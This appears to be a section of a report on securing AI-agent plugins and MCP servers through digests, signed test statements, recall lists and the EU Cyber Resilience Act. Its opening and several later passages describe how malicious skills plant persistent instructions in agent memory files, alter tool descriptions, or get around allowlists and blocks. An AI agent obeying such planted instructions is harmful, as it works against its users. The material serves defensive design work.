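If the agent made the change with its own tools, the transcript shows what it wrote and when. But a script could have edited the files directly, so a clean transcript doesn't prove that they are unchanged. Comparing the files with a backup from before the plugin was on the machine is a better test. Someone has to read the differences, because some will be legitimate notes, and an instruction such as "always use the company's approved installer" may be a sensible rule or a pointer to the attacker's repository.

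If there is no backup, it is safest to start with empty memory and new identity files, then copy back only the facts that the user recognises. The user also has to rebuild the search index, or the agent might still retrieve the old text. The agent loses months of accumulated preferences this way, and some users will refuse. They should at least remove any instruction to run, download or send something.

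If a stealer script ran on a machine, cleaning the agent's files isn't enough, because the script could also have changed startup files or installed other programs. NIST lists restoring from clean backups and rebuilding systems among the usual ways to recover. After a rebuild, the company should restore the agent's memory last, and only after reviewing it, because the backup could contain the attacker's instructions.

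## How existing standards and proposals fit together

A company that recalls a plugin has to find it in its inventory, test reports and records of tool calls. Standards or drafts exist for most of these records, but they identify the plugin in different ways. A Git repository uses a commit, a package registry uses a name and version, and an MCP message contains only the name of a tool. Someone has to match these identifiers by hand, usually during an incident.

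### Coverage of the four stages

The table lists each of the main standards and systems under the stage it serves most directly. "Adopted" means a standard is in general use or a standards body has published it.

| Stage | Standard or system | Status | Gap for plugins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Sigstore | Adopted | SKILL.md has no field for a signature |
| Installation | SLSA and in-toto | Adopted | Build records add little for skills that consist of text |
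| Installation | TUF | Adopted | It protects a registry's list, not a plugin fetched directly from a repository |
| Installation | SPDX and CycloneDX | Adopted | Inventories can miss programs that a skill tells the agent to download |
| Installation | Agent Skills specification | Open format in use | The header needs no version, digest or permissions |
| Installation | MCP Registry | Preview | Only packed bundles need a digest |
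| Runtime | Model Context Protocol | Adopted | It doesn't verify a server's name or version |
| Runtime | AgentBound | Research prototype | It can't confine a skill that consists of instructions |
| Runtime | FIDES and CaMeL | Research prototypes | They can mislabel replies from a plugin that remembers earlier calls |
| Runtime | Germline execution | Research prototype | It doesn't stop harmful commands |
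| Diagnosis | W3C Trace Context | Adopted | It links steps but doesn't identify the code that ran |
| Diagnosis | OpenTelemetry conventions for AI and MCP | Working draft | They have no standard field for a plugin's digest |
| Investigation | Confidential MCP | Developer preview | It attests the gateway but not the tool server |
| Investigation | ISO/IEC 27037 | Adopted | It doesn't cover cloud computing |
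| Investigation | OSV | Public database in use | Its entries rely on package names and versions, which skills may lack |

Installation has the most mature standards because the software industry had already developed them for ordinary packages. Diagnosis has the weakest coverage, and an investigator can follow a request through a trace without learning which version of a plugin handled it.

### The minimum that would join them

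Connecting these records requires agreement on an identifier, a manifest, a format for signed test statements and a way to publish revocations, but no new cryptography. An invented plugin called vat-helper, a local MCP server that calculates value-added tax, can serve as an example.

#### One identifier

The identifier should be computed from the plugin's files, so that anyone who has them can compute it without asking the publisher or a registry. For a local plugin, it could be the digest of the sorted file list, which a host can also use for pinning.

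Suppose this digest begins with 7c1e and ends with d94b for version 2.3.0 of vat-helper. It is calculated from the files rather than their archive because two archives of the same files can have different digests, for example if they store different timestamps. A host that has unpacked the archive may also no longer have it.

A digest of a whole skill can't cover the field that stores it, because writing the digest into the header of SKILL.md changes the file and therefore the digest. The standard has to either exclude that field from the calculation or keep the manifest in a separate file, and every tool has to follow the same rule.

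A remote server's identifier could come from its address and list of tools, but the identifier needs a visible prefix to show that it covers less. A bundle should list the identifiers of its parts, so that anyone recalling a skill can also find every bundle that contains it.

#### One manifest format

The closest proposal is a cross-platform manifest in OWASP's list of risks for skills. According to OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, the manifest is meant to keep security information intact when people reuse a skill on a different host. OWASP's *AST10 — Cross-Platform Reuse* describes one attack that exploits the differences between registries. The attacker publishes a skill in a registry that does little scanning, then uses its install count to promote it in a more trusted registry.

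The manifest lists the exact files that a skill may read or write and the domains it may contact. OWASP's example denies write access to MEMORY.md, SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, where a malicious skill could leave instructions that survive its removal. The manifest also has fields for the publisher's key, a digest of the complete package and a signature.

Test results belong in separate statements that the testers sign, rather than in the manifest. The publisher signs the manifest, which has a field for the scanner's name, the date of the last scan and the result, so a dishonest publisher could write "pass" without running a scan. A new scan would also require a new manifest, even if the plugin had not changed.

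The manifest also has a risk tier, from L0 for safe skills to L3 for destructive ones. In an unrelated proposal for signing MCP messages, L3 is the second-highest level of trust. A common format would have to state what such labels mean, or a host could read the L3 on a destructive skill as a sign of trust.

OWASP lists adoption by at least two major registries as a goal, so its format is still a proposal. OWASP's account of existing formats also needs checking, because it gives skill.json as the skill format for Claude Code, whereas Anthropic's specification uses SKILL.md.

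#### One form of test statement

In-toto's signed statements are a good basis, because build provenance already uses them and existing software can check the signatures. Each statement has a subject, which a digest identifies, and a body whose contents depend on the type of statement. For vat-helper, a testing laboratory could sign this:

```
Subject:   vat-helper 2.3.0
Digest:    7c1e…d94b
Test:      40 tasks in a sandbox
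Property:  no data sent to undeclared addresses
Agent:     name and version of the host and model
Result:    passed
Date:      6 May 2026
```

Several laboratories can sign statements about the same digest without changing the plugin or coordinating with each other. The host's operator decides which laboratories to trust and how old a result may be. A verification level, such as Metere's TESTED, can then be derived from these statements instead of from the publisher's own description.

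Signers and verifiers must also convert each statement into the same bytes, but current proposals do this differently. Metere's scheme for MCP servers sorts the members of every list before signing, while a competing draft uses a published method that keeps lists in their original order. The permissions ["write", "read"] would produce different bytes under the two schemes, so a signature made for one would fail under the other. The two proposals also use different signature algorithms.

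#### One way to publish a revocation

"Revocation" can mean cancelling a signing key, withdrawing a credential or recalling a plugin version. If a publisher's key is stolen, cancelling it stops the thief from signing new releases, but hosts still have to find out which existing releases are harmful. If a version has a calculation error, only that version needs to be recalled, and the publisher can keep using the same key.

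A recall statement therefore has to contain the plugin's identifier and the reason for the recall. Anyone could sign one, but each host would act only on statements from issuers its operator has chosen, such as the registry and the company's security team. Hosts shouldn't take the revocation list's address from the manifest, because a malicious publisher would put the address of an empty list there.

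With these pieces, the host can apply one rule whenever it starts a plugin:

load(id) = signed(id) and tested(id) and not recalled(id)

The host computes the identifier, id, from the installed files, then uses it to look up all three conditions. If the recall statement recommends a replacement, the host has to check that version as it would a new installation. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacked a publisher's account could recall a safe version and direct everyone to a malicious one.

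### Signed documents for remote servers

Three proposals ask the operators of MCP servers to publish or sign information about themselves. Each answers a different question.

*The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism* (Serra, 2026) describes how a client finds a server. A client that knows only a domain, such as example.com, fetches a manifest from a fixed address on that domain. The manifest gives the server's location, its login methods and a trust class, which ranges from "public" to "regulated". The operator can sign the manifest and publish the public key in the domain's DNS records.

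The client has to trust whoever controls the domain, because the operator chooses the trust class. The signature is also optional, so an intruder on the web server could change the server's location and delete the signature, and a client that didn't expect a signature wouldn't notice.

Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, adds approval by someone the host's operator already trusts. The server publishes a signed clearance statement, and the host checks it in this order:

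1. It confirms that the statement is for an MCP server and has a signature.
2. It looks up the signer's key in a list stored on the host and checks that the key hasn't expired.
3. It checks that this signer may approve servers for the stated level of secrecy.
4. It verifies the signature.
5. It compares the server's level with the level that the call requires.
6. If the statement names particular web hosts, it checks that the server is on one of them.

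Each level has a numeric rank, and a server at level s may handle a call that requires level r exactly when rank(s) ≥ rank(r). For example, a server cleared for internal data (rank 1) can't receive confidential data (rank 2). The host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and refuses calls to any other tool before it sends anything.

Metere had a language model generate 27,025 different tool names to try to get around this list, and the host refused them all. This is weak evidence of security, because the host accepts only exact matches and none of the names matched. A smaller set of attacks, also written by a language model, revealed that an earlier version accepted a genuine statement copied to a different web host, which is why the sixth check exists.

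Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, proposes signatures on individual messages and tool definitions. A "trust authority" issues each client or server a digital passport that contains its key. The client pins a digest of each tool's definition, including its author. The draft has five levels of trust:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| L0 | No verification |
| L1 | Signed messages and a passport from any trust authority |
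| L2 | A passport from an authority that the verifier already trusts |
| L3 | Signed tool definitions and proof that the passport's holder controls the web address |
| L4 | Authentication of both sides, live revocation checks and a security audit by the authority |

Even an L4 passport contains only the audited program's name and version, not a digest of its code. The operator could replace the code after the audit and keep the passport until someone revoked it.

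The three proposals differ in how they handle a remote server that changes a tool's description. Serra's manifest and Metere's clearance statement can both remain valid, because neither contains a digest of the full tool definitions. Metere's list of permitted tools doesn't help if the tool keeps its name. Sharif's draft does include such a digest, which changes with the description, so the client can block the tool. None of the three detects misuse of the data if the description stays the same.

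#### Status of the drafts

Serra and Sharif submitted their proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Both are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and the IETF does not endorse. Drafts last at most six months unless the author renews them. Version 04 of Serra's draft was due to expire on 25 September 2026, and version 00 of Sharif's on 14 September. Both dates have passed, so neither version is a sound basis for new software. Developers can check the IETF's document tracker for a newer version or a replacement before building on either draft.

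Serra also acknowledges two "Server Cards" proposals within the Model Context Protocol project that have the same goal. If the project adopts one of them, the IETF draft may become unnecessary.

Metere reports that his system runs in both versions of the Enclawed software. If a check fails, the open-source version warns the user but lets them continue, while the stricter version blocks the connection. Public MCP servers don't publish his clearance statements yet. Enclawed's best-known use, connecting to Google's Gmail server, relies instead on a signed local add-on with a list of permitted tools.

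The system also has no way to revoke a clearance statement, which Metere leaves for future work. If a plugin's digest were added today, the signature wouldn't protect it until a new version of the format included it, because verifiers have to ignore any field they don't know and leave it out of the signed text.

### Credentials and blockchain scores

Two research proposals cover more of a plugin's life, but they require new institutions. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses verifiable credentials, which are signed claims about a particular holder. A skill's distributor signs a credential that contains the skill's code digest and the permissions the skill needs. When an agent installs the skill, protected software called the kernel adds a signature that links the skill to that agent.

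Before another agent relies on the skill, it checks the distributor's signature, the link to the agent, the permissions and whether the credential is still valid. For the permissions, the rule is

P ⊆ S

where P is the set of permissions the skill needs and S is the largest set the agent may ever have. If vat-helper needs file and network access but the agent may only read files, the check fails.

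Everyone has to trust a Global Agent Registry, which issues agent identities and keeps a list of revoked identities. It resembles a certificate authority on the web, and several organisations could run it jointly. Everyone also has to trust each agent's kernel, because it holds the agent's signing key and signs the record of the agent's actions.

InterSAGE includes the plugin's digest in the skill's credential, but its signed records of actions have no field for it. Each entry contains the agent, the type of action, its parameters, the result and the time, among other things. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave performance tests and deployment experience to later publications.

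*Skillsets on the Chain* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the central registry with a blockchain that approved organisations run jointly. The blockchain stores each skill's description and an identifier derived from the skill's files, while the files are stored in IPFS, a distributed storage network. An agent that downloads a skill checks the files against this identifier. IPFS splits larger files into blocks before computing the identifier, so it usually differs from a plain SHA-256 digest of the same files. A common scheme would have to record both.

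A language model compares each feature in the skill's documentation with the code and decides whether it is present, missing or uncertain. The skill's trust score is the average of these results:

T = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here, n is the number of documented features, and each s is a value from 0 to 1. In tests on 171 skills from ClawHub, the model judged 83.91% of 1,478 features correctly. That leaves about 238 errors, an average of more than one per skill.

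The formula's more serious weakness for security is that it covers only features the publisher documented, so an undocumented back door doesn't lower the score. The Polymarket skills from ClawHavoc offered a search that seemed to work, so they could have scored well. BIV's comparison is more useful here because it also checks for capabilities the publisher didn't declare.

Publishers have a score too, which changes gradually with each new skill:

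new score = ρ × old score + (1 − ρ) × skill's score

If ρ is 0.9, a publisher with a score of 0.95 who uploads a skill with a score of 0 still has a score of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Someone who hijacks a respected account would inherit most of its reputation. The blockchain makes it hard to alter a score afterwards, but users still have to trust the language model that produced it. Gao and colleagues have tested the system only as a laboratory prototype.

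### The Agent Control Standard

The proposals so far concentrate on who supplied a plugin and what it claims to do. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* instead covers the agent while it works. It defines hooks, which are points where the host stops and applies a safety policy before continuing. The standard is meant to let an operator use one policy with different agent hosts.

Zenity, whose researchers traced the skills.sh campaign, originally developed the standard. According to Forkast, it launched in May 2026 and moved to OWASP in September. The launch statement on Business Wire says that no single company owns or controls it.

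For plugins, the most useful part is the agent bill of materials, a list of the components in an agent. Pillar Security, which took part in the project, describes it as a live inventory. A live inventory could help with a recall because, unlike a bill of materials from the time of publication, it could show a company which of its running agents contain the affected plugin.

The Agent Control Standard's conformance rules make only a small core mandatory in version 0.1.0. Trace events, the bill of materials and signatures are optional, so a host can comply even if it cannot list the plugins it has loaded. The project's roadmap also leaves converters to SPDX and CycloneDX for a later version. Until those exist, a company may need to search its agents and its ordinary software separately.

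Outsiders still have to trust the host's operator, who controls the software that applies the policy and could bypass a hook without leaving a record. Buyers also have to check which standard a product supports, because Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials. Microsoft's specification defines when a host applies its policies and how it enforces the results.

The following table compares the proposals:

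| Proposal | Who must be trusted | Stages | Use | What identifies the plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's skill format | The publisher, including for the scan result | Installation, and runtime if the host enforces permissions | Proposal | Digest of the package |
| Metere's clearance statements | Signers whose keys the operator has chosen | Installation, runtime and part of investigation | Enclawed's own software | Server name and address |
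| Serra's discovery draft | Whoever controls the domain | Installation | Unclear | Web address |
| Sharif's signing draft | The trust authority | Installation, runtime and part of investigation | Unclear | Digest of each tool's definition |
| InterSAGE | The global registry and each agent's kernel | Installation, runtime and investigation | Design only | Digest in the credential but not in the action record |
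| Blockchain trust scores | The blockchain's members and a language model | Mainly installation | Laboratory prototype | IPFS identifier |
| Agent Control Standard | The host's operator | Runtime, diagnosis and investigation | Early release, with unclear adoption | Entry in an optional bill of materials |

OWASP's skill format and the Agent Control Standard would complement each other best. Together they can record a plugin's digest at publication and its components and events while the agent runs. Both are now under OWASP, but the agent host would still have to copy the digest from the skill format into the Agent Control Standard's records.

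### One plugin from publication to recall

The history of vat-helper shows why that copying matters. Its publisher releases version 2.3.0 on 4 May, and a company installs it a week later. On 2 June, an employee in Germany asks an agent to prepare an invoice for €1,000 worth of printed books. The tax should be €70, at the reduced rate of 7%, but the plugin uses the standard rate of 19% and returns €190.

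| Step | Record in a joined scheme | Typical record today |
|---|---|---|
| Publication, 4 May | Signed manifest for 7c1e…d94b | Registry entry with a name, a version and the digest of the packed file |
| Test, 6 May | Laboratory's statement about 7c1e…d94b | Report in the scanner's own format |
| Installation, 11 May | Inventory entry for 7c1e…d94b on machine 14 | Name of the server and the command that starts it |
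| Tool call, 2 June | Call to "calculate_vat" in 7c1e…d94b | Tool name, with a server name and version that nobody has verified |
| Fault, 9 June | Diagnosis of 7c1e…d94b | Trace that leads to "calculate_vat" |
| Recall, 10 June | Recall statement for 7c1e…d94b | Advisory for a package name and version |

Today's formats don't link the files checked at installation to the records made once the plugin is running. During installation, the host has the plugin's files and can check their digest. After the host starts the plugin, the messages between them identify it only by its tool names and the name and version its server reports, so later records also refer to it only by name.

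The server can't repair this link, because a hostile server could send the digest of a harmless plugin. The host has to recompute the digest before it starts the program, then add it to the record of every call, which takes only 32 bytes per call.

In the joined scheme, the investigator finds 7c1e…d94b in the record of the wrong invoice and obtains the exact files it identifies. When the investigator sends the same arguments directly to the tool, it again returns €190, so the fault is in the plugin's code. The laboratory's statement is still correct because it covered only whether the plugin sent data to undeclared addresses. A laboratory therefore has to name the property it tested, not just write "passed".

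The digest also matters if the name is ambiguous. Suppose another developer adapts vat-helper for a different agent host and publishes the copy under the same name and version. The copy has the digest 3fa8…610c and a correct tax table. The company uses both, and its records contain 340 calls to "vat-helper 2.3.0". If the records didn't include digests, its accountants would have to check all 340 results, but with them they need to check only the 212 calls that used the faulty files. A recall that identified the plugin only by name and version would also disable the working copy.

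Most of the proposals would not have let investigators find those 212 calls. InterSAGE does not carry the digest through to the tool call, because its action records have no field for it. Sharif's signed messages would identify the tool's definition but not the code behind it. The blockchain would list the agents that downloaded the faulty files, which would help investigators find the machines but not the invoices. The Agent Control Standard could connect a call to the plugin if the host used both the bill of materials and trace events and put the same digest in each.

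On 10 June, the publisher signs a recall statement for 7c1e…d94b and recommends version 2.3.1. Each of the company's hosts finds the statement at its next check and refuses to load the old files. The hosts then check the new version's signature and test statements, as they would for any other installation. The company's inventory lists nine machines with the faulty files, including a laptop that has been switched off since May. The laptop's host will block the plugin the next time it starts, but only if it fetches a current revocation list first.

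## Obstacles to a common scheme

A company could apply the vat-helper scheme to its own machines today by recording digests, signing its own test statements and keeping its own recall list. Extending the scheme to everyone would require registries, publishers, testing laboratories and agent vendors to do extra work that would mostly benefit others.

### Registries gain from easy publication

A large catalogue attracts users, and every check before publication slows its growth. If a malicious skill gets through, the registry loses some of its reputation, but the stolen passwords and money belong to its users. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the major community marketplaces don't require a security review before publication.

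OpenAI's former store for ChatGPT plugins required a review, with both automated and human checks. Those plugins ran on their providers' servers and could carry out only the operations listed in their manifests. Few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI closed the system on 9 April 2024. Li and colleagues attribute the low adoption to the programming skills that developers needed and the narrow range of things a plugin could do, so the case is weak evidence that mandatory review drives people away.

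PyPI is evidence that an open registry can deal with malware quickly. Anyone can publish there for free, yet researchers reported the skills.sh attacker's packages within hours, while the attacker's skills stayed online for weeks. A skill registry could also publish new entries immediately but keep them out of search results and trending lists until tests are complete. It would have to treat updates the same way, since an update can make a harmless skill malicious.

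### Small publishers can't pay for audits

Expert audits cost much more than automated tests. If an audit costs €2,000 per release, a volunteer who publishes 12 releases a year of a free plugin would owe €24,000 a year. The volunteer would probably ignore the scheme or publish fewer updates, including security fixes. If 10,000 companies that use the plugin split the bill, each would owe €2.40 a year, but each would rather let the others pay.

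*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, allows the European Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software. Manufacturers that build on the software, users and public administrations could pay for an attestation so that the volunteer wouldn't have to.

Sponsors would choose the plugins they depend on, so rarely used ones might never get an audit. Instead of banning those, a host can run them in a confined agent without access to secrets, which costs the publisher nothing.

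### Agent vendors control the enforcement point

The agent host is the only program that always handles a plugin before the agent uses it, so its vendor decides whether a failed check has any effect. But vendors also want to offer many plugins and rarely interrupt users, and some may want to favour their own marketplaces. They responded differently to Plugin4Shell, which is one reason to doubt that they will act together.

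Enforcement can vary even within one company. According to Li and colleagues, the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, which now offers isolation as an option.

Business customers can put pressure on vendors. The Cyber Resilience Act leaves public and private buyers free to demand more security than the legal minimum, so a large company could refuse to buy a host that doesn't check digests. The company can also confine the host or route its tool calls through a gateway. Individual users lack this bargaining power and usually lack the expertise to set up such controls.

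Vendors could agree on common rules through the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which now oversees both MCP and the Agent Skills specification. However, the skills specification doesn't require hosts to enforce the permissions a skill declares, so the foundation's members would have to add that requirement and then implement it.

### One authority or several

A single authority would give every host the same answer about a plugin. It could also make a mistake that affects every host, or delay a competitor's plugin for commercial or political reasons. Having several authorities would limit the power of each, but they would sometimes disagree.

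Disagreement is manageable if the host has a rule for it. Suppose each authority wrongly approves 10% of malicious plugins and wrongly rejects 2% of harmless ones, and the authorities make their mistakes independently:

| Rule for loading a plugin | Malicious plugins admitted | Harmless plugins rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The only authority approves | 10% | 2% |
| At least one of three approves | 27.1% | 0.0008% |
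| At least two of three approve | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| All three approve | 0.1% | 5.9% |

Requiring approval from two of three authorities works better on both measures than relying on one. If each authority independently approves 10% of malicious plugins, at least two of the three will approve 2.8% of them (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028). Three tests cost more than one, however, and the advantage shrinks if all three authorities use the same scanner, because they would miss many of the same attacks.

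Most users will keep the host's default list of authorities, so the vendor that sets the list will have much of the power that a central authority would have had. Publishing the criteria for the list and letting users change it would limit that power but not remove it.

### The precedent of browser-extension stores

Browser vendors faced a similar problem with extensions, small programs that add functions to a browser. On 27 May 2014, Google began enforcing a rule that Chrome on Windows could install extensions only from the Chrome Web Store. Chrome also disabled many extensions that were already installed from elsewhere. Google extended the rule to Macs in 2015.

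Mozilla chose a less centralised arrangement. Developers could still distribute extensions from their own websites, but they had to submit them to Mozilla for signing. Firefox began blocking unsigned extensions by default in version 43, released in December 2015. Version 48, released in August 2016, removed the setting that let ordinary users turn this check off.

These rules also made recall possible. In February 2021, Google disabled The Great Suspender on the machines of its about two million users after the extension's new owner had added suspicious code. No agent vendor can currently disable a skill on every host that uses it.

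Central control of browser extensions has both disabled harmless extensions and let malicious code through. In May 2019, Mozilla let a signing certificate expire, and Firefox disabled nearly all users' extensions. In December 2024, an attacker tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven into giving access to its Chrome Web Store account. The attacker then published a malicious update to the company's extension, which had about 400,000 users, and the update passed Google's review. Liu, Wang and colleagues also cite research that found 4,410 Chrome extensions stealing search queries.

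Vendors can also use their control in ways that suit their other businesses. Starting in 2024, Google phased out an older extension format that the ad blocker uBlock Origin depended on. Google cited security, privacy and performance, while critics pointed out that the company earns most of its money from advertising.

The comparison with plugins is limited in three ways:

- **Access:** Liu, Wang and colleagues note that browser extensions run in a sandbox, whereas skills can run code with full access. A mistake in reviewing a skill can therefore do more damage.
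- **Control:** Google runs both Chrome and its store. Several dozen agent products use the same skill format, and no single company controls them.
- **Users:** Chrome still lets developers load unreviewed extensions from a folder. Many users of coding agents are developers, so the same exception would cover much of the population at risk.

Reviewers of skills also have to judge plain-language instructions, which are harder to test than code.

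### The precedent of Certificate Transparency

A website's certificate links its domain name to a cryptographic key, and browsers trust certificates from a limited number of companies called certificate authorities. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates, including one for Google that attackers used to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, specified in 2013, a system of public logs in which domain owners can look for certificates they didn't request.

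Browsers made it effective in stages:

| Date | Enforcement step |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | Chrome required logging for new "extended validation" certificates and withheld the green company name from those that didn't comply |
| 30 April 2018 | Chrome's requirement began to apply to all newly issued public certificates |
| July 2018 | Chrome 68 began to show a full-page warning for certificates that broke this rule |
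| October 2018 | Apple introduced a similar requirement for new certificates |
| February 2025 | Firefox began enforcement on desktop computers |

To comply, a certificate authority submits the certificate to several logs and gets a signed timestamp from each. The browser checks these timestamps when it connects to the website. Certificates from an authority that ignored the rule would not have worked in Chrome, so authorities had a strong commercial reason to comply.

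In September 2015, before logging became compulsory for all certificates, Google used the logs to discover that Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

Agent vendors could copy this approach by refusing any new plugin release that isn't in a public log. They could start with plugins that request access to credentials, show a warning for a year, and then block unlogged releases. This would support the scheme's identity checks, because publishers could find releases in the log that they hadn't made.

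It would help much less with testing. The owner of google.com can recognise a false certificate because it knows which ones it requested, but nobody has a similar way to know what a stranger's plugin will do, and a malicious publisher won't report its own release. Certificates issued before the rule also expired within a few years, whereas an old skill can stay on a machine indefinitely.

Enforcement would also be harder than it was for web certificates. A few companies issued most certificates and could spread the cost of compliance over many customers, whereas thousands of volunteers publish plugins. A browser also has to process a certificate to make a secure connection, but an agent can follow instructions from any text it reads. If a skill is blocked, a user can paste its text into the conversation, and the host may treat it as an ordinary request.

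### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers of hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of the others apply from 11 December 2027. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the reporting duties also cover products that were on the market before 11 December 2027.

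A manufacturer must report a vulnerability once it has reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it. It must also report severe security incidents. The report goes to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and a national response team in stages:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
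| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on an incident | One month after the fuller notification |

ENISA opened its reporting platform on the day the duty to report began. The independent legal guide cyberresilienceact.eu notes that the platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. Manufacturers therefore need their own records to prove that they met the reporting deadline.

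From December 2027, manufacturers must also draw up a bill of materials for each product. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can request it, but the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it. A company that wants to search its plugins for a vulnerable library may therefore have to negotiate access to their bills of materials. The Commission may prescribe a format, which would help because the formats in use today are incompatible.

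#### Free skills and remote servers

A free skill usually falls outside the Act if an individual shares it without a commercial purpose. A remote MCP server usually falls outside as well, unless it is part of a product that the same company supplies. The table applies the rules to typical cases:

| Case | Likely position | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| An individual's free, open-source skill with scripts | Outside | Donations can count as payment if users effectively need to donate to get access |
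| A company's free skill that helps sell its paid service | Probably covered | How close the link to the paid service must be |
| A skill that contains only prose | Unclear | Whether instructions to a model count as software |
| A local MCP server that a company sells | Covered | Little, since it is software that runs on the user's machine |
| A remote MCP server offered on its own | Generally outside | How to treat one that comes with a small local program |
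| A remote server that its operator's own local product needs to work | Covered as part of that product | Which functions count as needing it |
| A registry that only hosts plugins | Outside | When its business model makes it a commercial distributor |
| A commercial agent host that users install | Covered | Whether the vendor is responsible for plugins that users add later |

The first two rows follow from the Act's test of commercial activity. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that free open-source software can still count as a commercial product if its publisher uses it to make money from something else. An organisation that supports free software for commercial use without selling it may instead be an "open-source software steward". From December 2027, stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*, but authorities can't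 fine them for breaking the Act.

Skills written only in prose are the hardest to classify under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act defines software as the part of an electronic system that "consists of computer code". The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) describes source code as instructions in a programming language. A SKILL.md file can make an agent delete files, but it is written in ordinary English, so a court could reasonably decide either way on whether it is software.

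Whether a remote server counts as part of a product depends on who developed the server and for which product. If a company sells a desktop program that can't work without the company's own MCP server, the server is part of that product, but an unrelated company's server doesn't become part of Claude Code when a user connects to it. A separate EU directive on network security may apply to the server's operator if the operator provides cloud services and is at least medium-sized.

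The Commission approved the final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) on 27 July 2026. Orrick describes it as adopted, while cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* says formal adoption must wait for translations into all EU languages. Either way, the guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Even for a plugin that the Act covers, legal conformity can't replace a test statement about a digest. Most manufacturers are allowed to assess their own products, and a minor update doesn't require a new assessment. Versions 2.3.0 and 2.3.1 of vat-helper could therefore share one assessment despite having different digests. The reporting duty also depends on the manufacturer's honesty, so someone who publishes malware on purpose won't report it.

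### Who can order a recall, and who pays for a mistake

A registry can remove a plugin from its catalogue, and an agent vendor can block it in its own product, but neither can order the other to act. An attacker whose plugin works in several vendors' products can therefore keep using it in any product where the vendor has not yet blocked it.

Vendors could solve much of this by agreement. Chrome, Firefox and Safari compete, but all three use Google's Safe Browsing list to warn people about dangerous websites. Agent vendors could subscribe to a shared recall list in the same way, with a deadline for action and an appeals process. This would not require a law, but a vendor could leave the arrangement or ignore an entry.

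The Cyber Resilience Act will give public authorities stronger powers over the products it covers. A national authority can require a company to make a product safe, withdraw it or recall it. In exceptional cases, the Commission can order a recall across the EU if national authorities haven't acted effectively. But an order to an anonymous publisher achieves little, and many free skills fall outside the Act. An authority might instead argue that an agent host is itself unsafe if it keeps loading known malware, but this argument is untested.

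The legal definition of recall is another difficulty. The Act takes it from an older law in which a recall aims to get a product back from its user. A user can't usefully return a plugin that is a folder of text, and deleting it doesn't undo the theft of passwords or changes to memory files.

Liability for a wrong approval is equally unclear. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 but excludes "the mere source code of software". A skill's Python script is both source code and the program that runs, so it's uncertain whether the directive covers it.

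The laboratory that approved a plugin normally isn't its manufacturer, so the victim of an attack would probably have to prove that the laboratory was negligent or broke a contract. That is difficult if the laboratory ran the agreed test correctly and the test couldn't detect the attack.

Making laboratories pay for every missed attack would give them a reason to test well, but it could also make approval unaffordable. If a laboratory assessed 10,000 plugins, 16 of them malicious, and its test detected 87% of those, it would approve about two malicious plugins on average. If each caused €5 million in losses, the laboratory would owe about €10.4 million, or €1,040 for every plugin it assessed.

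A limited form of liability is more realistic. The laboratory could state exactly which property it tested, accept responsibility for careless work up to a fixed amount, and insure itself for that amount. Users would still bear the remaining losses, but they would know this before relying on the approval.

### NIST's work on agent standards

In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to develop standards with industry. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

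NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims for agents that work securely for their users and exchange information easily with other systems. It doesn't impose legal duties on publishers of free skills or operators of remote MCP servers. Its work on identity could still matter for remote servers, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes many of them and users can't check their code against a digest.

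NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about agent identity by 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury advised institutions to take part early because the resulting standards could influence purchasing requirements and supervisors' decisions. A bank might then have to use a host that checks plugins even if no law requires the vendor to build one. It is not yet clear whether NIST's standards will cover plugin testing and recall or only the identity of the agents that use plugins.
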